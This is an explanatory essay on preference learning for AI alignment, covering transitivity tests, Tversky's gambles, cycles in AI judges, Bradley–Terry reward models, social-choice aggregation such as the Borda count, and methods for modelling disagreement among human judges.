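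Weak stochastic transitivity can be much easier to establish. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find a violation is not evidence that the condition holds, because there may be too little data. His test therefore starts from the hypothesis that the condition fails and rejects it when the data are far enough from any set of probabilities that forms a cycle. For the 60 labels in the example, the test statistic is 7.7, above the 5% threshold of 4.23. These labels are therefore enough to support a transitive order, even though they can't settle whether the product rule holds. The test needs far more data when choices are closer to even. If all three shares are 55%, it takes more than 400 labels per pair for the statistic to reach the threshold on average.

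With more items, the product rule imposes more conditions. Ten answers have 45 pair probabilities and nine free scores, which leaves 36 independent conditions to test. The standard test compares the likelihood of the Bradley–Terry fit with that of a model that gives each pair its own probability. According to *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), the Bradley–Terry model can be tested under requirements on the number of items and comparisons similar to those for estimating its scores.

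Most preference datasets can't support any of these tests. Datasets with two answers per prompt contain no triples, and a judge who ranks several answers at once can't produce a cycle. Testing the product rule requires collecting repeated comparisons of at least three answers to the same prompt.

### Tversky's gambles

Much of the debate about whether people's choices form cycles goes back to Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He designed five gambles, a to e, in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chances as slices of a disc, without numbers. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

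He gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary session and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by his test. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Multiplying the odds for the first four pairs gives a predicted 99.7% chance of choosing a over e.

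Selecting the participants doesn't invalidate the finding for those eight people, as Tversky noted, but it means we can't use the experiment to estimate how common such cycles are. He had set out to learn whether they could be produced reliably.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged this evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), partly on statistical grounds. Iverson and Falmagne had shown in 1985 that Tversky's test used the wrong reference distribution, and that only one participant's violation was significant under the correct one.

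The rest of the objection is that a violation can occur even when a person's preferences are consistent at any given time. In their example, a professor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom. From nearest to farthest, the places rank A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her preferences on any one day are consistent.

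They therefore tested whether each choice could come from some consistent ranking, allowing the ranking to change from one choice to the next. For five gambles this amounts to requiring, for any three of them,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Only one of Tversky's eight participants violated this significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 18 people they had not screened and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting datasets, both from the same person, showed significant violations, which is no more than expected by chance at the 5% level.

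This is good evidence that people's preferences can be consistent at any given moment, but it doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices. Tversky's first participant passes the 2011 test, with a p-value of 0.34. Yet that participant's win totals are so similar for all five gambles that a Bradley–Terry fit, which gives each gamble a single score, predicts shares between 44% and 56% for every pair. The actual shares range from 15% to 85%, so we learn almost nothing about this person's choices from the scores. The standard test of fit gives a statistic of about 51, well above the 5% threshold of 12.6.

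Other researchers still see cycles in such data. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many datasets that violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which cycles could be the most common pattern. Intransitive choices seem to depend heavily on the options, so we can't infer from results for gambles how often judges of AI answers will make cyclic choices.

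### Cycles in judgements of AI answers

The clearest recent evidence about human judges comes from Arena votes, where Bakshi and colleagues found a gap between direct and indirect comparisons of related models. This gap violates the product rule without creating a cycle.

AI judges are easier to test because they can compare the same answers repeatedly and cheaply. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from three language models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of prompts when one model was clearly best and another clearly worst, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whichever models it compared. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely distinguishing the answers.

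*ELSPR* (2025) attributes cycles in AI judgements to answers that are almost equally good or that excel in different ways, for instance when one is the most rigorous and another the most vivid. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that having the judge reason in writing before it decides made pairwise judgements more accurate but less transitive.

A cycle rate alone can't show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If a judge follows the model exactly, with probabilities of 75%, 75% and 90%, three independent choices form a cycle 11% of the time. Repeated comparisons of the same three answers are more informative, because the model predicts that cycles in the two directions are equally frequent. If one direction occurred 40 times and the other 10, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

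Xu and colleagues measured departures from the product rule more directly. They used the judge's probabilities for two of the pairs to predict its probability for the third, then measured the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities. For GPT-4-Turbo, this distance was larger when the models were closer in quality. Part of the inconsistency came from the judge's sensitivity to the order of the answers, which they reduced by showing each pair in both orders.

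The most thorough test of strong stochastic transitivity uses language models' choices between things other than AI answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They varied the wording and showed every pair in both orders. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than a single score with independent noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. For example, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

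Chawla and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model switches between several rankings, like the professor with three classrooms. Such a mixture often predicted held-out choices better than one Bradley–Terry model. But switching can't be the whole explanation, because for Gemma 4 31B the mixture needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks, even though the fixed-wording tests showed significant violations on every task.

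### Labels that depend on one another

All of these tests assume that labels are independent, but one judge often supplies many labels, and that judge's quirks affect all of them. If each judge supplies 50 labels whose errors have a correlation of just 0.02, the variance of an average is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times what it would be if the labels were independent, so they provide about as much information as half as many independent labels. An analyst can allow for this by resampling whole judges instead of single labels when estimating standard errors.

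Earlier choices can also influence later ones. A judge who has just picked the left-hand answer might pick the left again out of habit, or switch sides to seem balanced. Cox's framework can test for this because it allows variables that depend on the sequence itself:

log-odds that the left answer wins = s_left − s_right + α + γh

Here h is +1 if the judge's previous choice was the left answer and −1 if it was the right. With α = 0 and γ = 0.2, a judge comparing two evenly matched answers picks the left one 55% of the time after a left choice and 45% of the time after a right one. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability takes about 800 labels.

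γ can be positive even when no choice influences the next. If some judges always favor the left option and others always favor the right, a left choice will often follow another left choice. Giving each judge a separate constant removes this explanation but adds many parameters, the same problem Cox met with matched pairs, especially when each judge supplies few labels. His conditional test avoids estimating the constants. For judges who see pairs of similar difficulty throughout, it compares how often a left choice follows another with how often this would happen in other orderings of the same judge's choices.

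Detecting fatigue requires a different variable, because a tired judge may choose less reliably without favouring either side, which shrinks the effect of the score difference. Multiplying the score difference by the number of pairs already judged gives a variable that can detect this. If the effect halves by the end of a session, a 75% probability of choosing one response falls to 63%.

Independence is also contested in the debate about Tversky's gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that each choice is a fresh random draw from a person's possible rankings. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a comment on their paper, Birnbaum (2011) questions this assumption. It would fail if a student offered the professor all three pairs on the same day, because her choices would follow a single ranking and could never form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues tried to reduce such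 dependence in their experiment by inserting unrelated gambles and leaving at least five trials from the same set before repeating a pair.

### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

As with Arena's reweighting of votes, the mix of pairs changes the values that the scores converge to only if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The fit is then a compromise that favours the pairs with the most labels. Suppose judges choose A over B, B over C and C over A 75% of the time each. One developer collects few labels on C against A, and another collects few on A against B:

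| Pair | True share | First developer: labels | First developer: prediction | Second developer: labels | Second developer: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 100 | 69% | 10 | 17% |
| B over C | 75% | 100 | 69% | 100 | 69% |
| C over A | 75% | 10 | 17% | 100 | 69% |

The first developer's scores rank the answers A, B, C, while the second developer's scores rank them B, C, A. Neither ranking comes from a fitting error, and collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions would leave the scores unchanged. If every pair had the same number of labels, all three answers would get the same score.

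The problem barely shows in held-out accuracy. If the first developer's test labels have the same mix of pairs as the training labels, the model is right 72.6% of the time, close to the ceiling of 75%. The large error on C against A affects only 10 labels in 210. That error becomes important if a policy learns to write A where C was the alternative, or if someone reads the scores as a ranking.

Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they ranked language models by win rate against one fixed opponent. Changing the opponent changed the order. When they instead compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The ranking still depends on which pairs judges compare, but this method spreads the comparisons evenly, so no single opponent determines the result.

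### Predicting each pair directly

A model can avoid the compromise by giving up scores for individual answers. A general pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both answers as input and outputs a number g:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(g(x, y₁, y₂)), with g(x, y₂, y₁) = −g(x, y₁, y₂)

The condition on g ensures that the two probabilities add up to 1. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which g is a difference between two rewards. Without that restriction, g can represent the 75% cycle exactly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the same idea to compare language models, giving each pair of models its own preference probability on each prompt.

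The drawback is that the model no longer provides a ranking. A developer who needs one has to choose a rule for turning pair probabilities into an order, such as ranking answers by their average chance of beating the others. In the 75% cycle, that average is 50% for all three answers.

Training a policy also requires a new objective, because there is no reward to maximise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, a proposal by Munos and colleagues that treats training as a game between two policies. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. For the 75% cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

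The Nash policy can be surprising when the cycle is uneven. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, the policy produces C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. A has the highest average win rate, but a policy that always produced A would lose to one that always produced C. It is debatable whether that makes C the better answer to give users, especially since B, which A beats easily, affects the result only by being an option in the game.

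How much separate estimates for each pair improve the fit depends on how badly the product rule fails. For the triple with shares of 75%, 75% and 80%, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels predicts 70%, 70% and 85%. Its average log loss is only 0.006 above the minimum of 0.542. Separate estimates remove that excess but add sampling error. By a rough calculation, they predict new choices better only with more than about 26 labels per pair. With fewer labels, Bradley–Terry predicts better even though its product rule is wrong for this triple. For the 75% cycle, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.131 above the minimum, so separate estimates are better after just a few labels.

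Xu and colleagues found cycles on individual prompts but none in GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among 20 language models, which supports the reply that an approximate score may be good enough. Sun and colleagues argue that a developer often needs only the order, which also makes small violations of the product rule less worrying. Their argument doesn't apply to true cycles, where no consistent order exists, or to policy training with a divergence penalty. A practical compromise is to keep the scores and collect direct comparisons for the pairs where an error would do the most harm.

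## Fitting one scale to people who disagree

Every judge can follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly while their combined labels violate it. Suppose half of the judges give answers A, B and C strengths of 9, 3 and 1, and the other half are indifferent among all three. The pooled preference for each pair is the average of the two groups' probabilities:

| Pair | First half | Second half | Pooled preference |
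|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| B over C | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| A over C | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The pooled odds are 5 to 3 for each of the first two pairs, so the product rule predicts odds of 25 to 9 for A over C, or 73.5%, but the true figure is 70%. The rule fails because pooling averages probabilities, while the model multiplies odds. The indifferent judges keep the pooled preference for A below 75%, however good A is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce a mixture of several.

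In this example, with equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best single fit is wrong by only 1.3 points on every pair. Detecting the violation with 80% probability would take about 3,400 labels per pair. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that judges agree.

### Majorities and averages

Disagreement matters more when some judges care much more than others. Suppose A's score minus B's is +2 for 60% of judges and −4 for the other 40%. The first group chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second 1.8%, so the pooled preference for A is 53.6%. But the mean score difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B.

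The logistic curve is nearly flat at −4, so stronger objections from the second group would barely change how often judges choose A. If that group's difference were −40, judges would still choose A 52.8% of the time. At −4, the fitted score difference is only 0.14, but training the policy on it with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of writing A by about 4. Training on the mean difference would instead divide those odds by about 55.

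Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Their labels teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

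More labels of the same kind don't solve the problem, because a population in which every judge has a score difference of 0.14 would also choose A 53.6% of the time, and in that population A has the higher mean score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons of every pair can't always recover the order of the mean scores.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit this could cost. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person picks the better answer with probability σ(η × difference in utility), where a higher η means more consistent choices. If each judge supplies one label, then for any method there are populations in which the best policy's average utility exceeds the method's by a factor of about

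(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

or more. This is 1.08 at η = 1 and 2.53 at η = 5. Consistent judges make the problem worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care. For a single pooled score the worst case is at least about η when η is large, and Nash learning from human feedback achieves about η/2. A limit on divergence from the reference policy can make the worst case for pooled scores grow exponentially with η. These bounds describe the least favourable populations, so they don't tell a developer what pooling costs in a typical one.

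### Comparing scores between people

Averaging score differences across judges is meaningful only if all the judges' scores use the same unit. The Bradley–Terry model gives no reason to assume they do, because its unit depends on how reliably each judge chooses. A careful reader can have twice the score difference of a hurried reader even when both have the same amount at stake.

Some economists reject such comparisons. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book founded modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning, and he worked only from individual rankings. Neither would have accepted Gölz and colleagues' assumption of a common scale from 0 to 1. Shirali and colleagues defend the mean as the natural target for a single policy, but they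 call the choice a social and policy question. They also accept that in some cases people may not have a reward function.

Their argument for the mean is partly technical. Adding a constant to all of a person's scores doesn't change which answers they choose, so a rule for combining people's scores should not depend on that constant. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities to favour broadly acceptable outcomes, does depend on it. Suppose one answer gives two people scores of 2 each, and another gives them 3 and 1. The products are 4 and 3, so the first answer wins. If we add 10 to both of the second person's scores, the products become 24 and 33, and the second answer wins. Weighted averages avoid this problem, but they still need a common unit.

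### The Borda count

A pooled fit can also be read as an election, and this reading doesn't require comparing scores between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a judge prefers an answer to the others in the set. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter places lower.

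*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that if all answers face the same opponents, an answer with more wins must have a higher score. At the best fit, each answer's expected wins equal its observed wins, and expected wins rise with the score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate free score for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty to keep the scores finite. Halpern and colleagues relax the equal-frequency condition by drawing opponents from any fixed distribution, but comparisons with common opponents then count for more.

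The order can therefore change even when nobody's opinion does. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of judge score three answers. One type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest mean. Suppose the first two answers are sampled equally often for comparison. The second answer also has the highest Borda count when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but the first answer has the highest count when the third makes up 4%.

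This example depends on a near-tie, so they also looked at real opinions. They estimated scores for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. Changing these frequencies could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The ranking for the other 80% did not depend on them.

Borda counts also favour compromises. Another of their examples has three equally large groups of readers who score summaries of different lengths:

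| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary ranks first despite having the lowest mean. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more neutrally, as a preference for answers that no group strongly opposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous too.

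The Borda order matches the order of mean scores if judges' deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild technical condition holds. Random error may meet these requirements, but disagreement over values often won't, because some answers divide people much more than others.

Borda's rule also gives voters a reason to misreport, since placing a favourite's strongest rival last can help the favourite win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive. Averaging stated scores would not remove this incentive, because people could exaggerate their scores.

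### Conditions on a fair ranking

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by the conditions, or axioms, they satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Under Pareto optimality, if every judge prefers A to B, A must get a higher reward than B. Under pairwise majority consistency, if the majority's preferences form a ranking and the reward model can produce that ranking, it must do so.

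When each answer's score can vary freely and the numbers of comparisons are equal, a Bradley–Terry fit meets the first condition, because an answer that everyone ranks above another also has the higher Borda count. It can fail the second condition, as in the earlier case where B ranked first although the majority preferred A to both alternatives. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can fail both conditions. Replacing the logistic loss with another standard convex loss doesn't prevent these failures.

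It seems odd that a model could contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example that needs only one judge. Suppose the judge scores an answer as half its first feature plus its second:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Judge's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
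| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The fitted reward is also a weighted sum, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1. The loss depends mostly on the two comparisons with A, which differs from B and C mainly in the first feature. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on that feature and ranks B above C, although the only judge prefers C. With several judges, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary, because the loss on their conflicting labels already penalises large reward differences.

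Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward functions: polynomials of any fixed degree, and networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. But each proof fixes the size of the reward function first and then constructs answers on which it fails, so we can infer little about how often a large reward model fails on real labels. Pareto optimality also applies only where judges are unanimous, which is rare when there are many of them. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

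Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. It considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences and chooses among them by counting majority wins. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss but change the data so that the feature differences between compared answers are equally long and point evenly in all directions. Under further assumptions, this restores Pareto optimality for linear rewards, but majority consistency can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preferences.

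Near-duplicate answers are a separate problem because each copy counts as another opponent in the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. This correction keeps the scores stable when someone adds a paraphrase, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

### What a second label reveals

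A single label from each judge can't distinguish lasting disagreement from wavering or from forced choices between answers the judge considers equal. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that letting judges abstain reveals how many have no preference, and that asking the same judges twice reveals how much of the disagreement persists.

In the population with score differences of +2 and −4, two different judges agree 50.3% of the time, while the same judge asked twice gives the same answer 86.0% of the time. If every judge had a difference of 0.14, both figures would be 50.3%. The comparison assumes that the second answer is a fresh choice, because a judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a stronger preference than they do.

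Two labels on a pair still don't identify the mean. With two groups, there are three unknowns (one group's share and the two score differences), but a pair of repeated labels gives only two independent frequencies. Labels on other pairs can supply the missing information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies what binary labels can reveal about hidden groups. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary of this and related work, two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the whole distribution of types under mild structural conditions.

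Even when identification is possible in principle, it can require a lot of data. For a single question whose true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs for action, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of labels. That bound is conservative, and their method worked in simulations with at most 64 repeats. In practice, a developer would have to combine evidence from many similar questions.

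### Separate scores for groups and judges

A mixture model assumes a small number of groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and estimates both the scores and the groups' sizes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews when pooled preferences alone are enough to do this. Some two-group mixtures are impossible to tell apart, but with at least five items and data on every pair, the preferences uniquely determine almost all of them.

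Counting parameters suggests why five items are needed. With five items, a model with two groups has nine unknowns, and the ten pairs supply ten probabilities. With four items, it has seven unknowns and only six probabilities. The result requires accurate probabilities for all ten pairs and prior knowledge that there are exactly two groups, and a dataset with two answers per prompt provides neither.

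If the data record who supplied each label, a developer can fit scores for individual judges. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives judge n the reward

r_n(x,y) = Σ w_nk V_k(x,y)

where the functions V_k are common to all judges and the weights w_nk belong to judge n. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Training fits both together with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. With five shared functions, each judge adds only four free numbers, so a modest number of labels per judge may be enough. The judges also have to differ from one another. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines how much diversity is necessary, since people who all weight the shared functions alike reveal only one combination of them.

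A developer who wants a single policy can then average the judges' rewards and use the average to relabel the data. Shirali and colleagues also found a way to estimate the mean without fitting separate rewards. They collect one label from each type of judge and keep only the pairs on which all types agree. The log-odds that a unanimous choice favours A equal the sum of the types' score differences, so dividing by the number of types gives the mean difference.

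Discarding panels that disagree can waste a lot of data. With three types at +2 and two at −4, only about one panel in 540 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges on the right answer has to discard the disagreements.

They tested the method with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the mean reward, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For DPO the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison favours the new method, because they kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed and did not count the discarded ones. Pooling also did notably well, given that the types wanted opposite things.

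### A distribution of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning can be used without knowing which judge gave each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a network to output a distribution of possible scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other outputs probabilities for a set of fixed score levels. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects how judges rate the answer.

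Their experiment used a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The models did not know which instruction applied to which label. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how accurately it predicted labels for helpfulness:

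| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

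The cautious versions use the bottom 1% of each answer's distribution instead of its mean. Without this change, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, so it accounts for the whole improvement. The models did detect the mixture of labels. The text explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mean-and-variance model trained on both kinds of label, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on one kind.

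The experiment compared reward models' preferences but did not train a chatbot on them. Caution was also clearly appropriate because the low scores came from judges looking for harm. But the same rule would penalise an answer that a minority badly needs and others dislike, such as the advice about Pell Grants.

Both versions draw the scores of two answers independently, so they can't represent that the people who love one answer hate the other. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has the same limitation. It can also train on labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each answer, which fix the scale. Adding these labels changed average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.7 points in either direction, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the score distributions match real disagreement.

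### Separate scores per criterion

If people disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently, a developer can score each quality separately. This requires ratings of each quality, which are much scarcer than simple comparisons. Zhang and colleagues note that ratings by language models are often poor and that good human ratings are hard to collect in large numbers. They train jointly on comparisons and ratings, which partly makes up for the shortage of good ratings and enabled a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline trained on the same ratings.

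In the jailbreak experiment, the model trained on harmlessness labels rarely preferred a harmful answer but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so a developer would need separate scores for harmlessness and helpfulness. Someone then has to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given risk of harm. If the labels are pooled instead, the number of labels of each kind determines that tradeoff.

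### The case for pooling

Pooling is simple, works with one label per judge and requires no records about individuals. The alternatives need repeated labels, judge identities or detailed ratings, all of which cost money to collect, and identities also raise privacy concerns. When judges mostly agree, the alternatives' extra parameters may add more error than they remove.

A company that deploys one policy also has to decide how to settle disagreements. Shirali and colleagues point out that a developer may not know a user's type when the user asks a question, and that a common standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

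One policy can serve everyone without always giving the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting several reward functions whose combined choices match the pooled preferences, training a policy on each, and picking one of these policies at random for each request. This preserves variety when several answers are acceptable, but it is a poor way to handle medical questions, because some users would receive dangerous advice if a minority of judges had preferred it.
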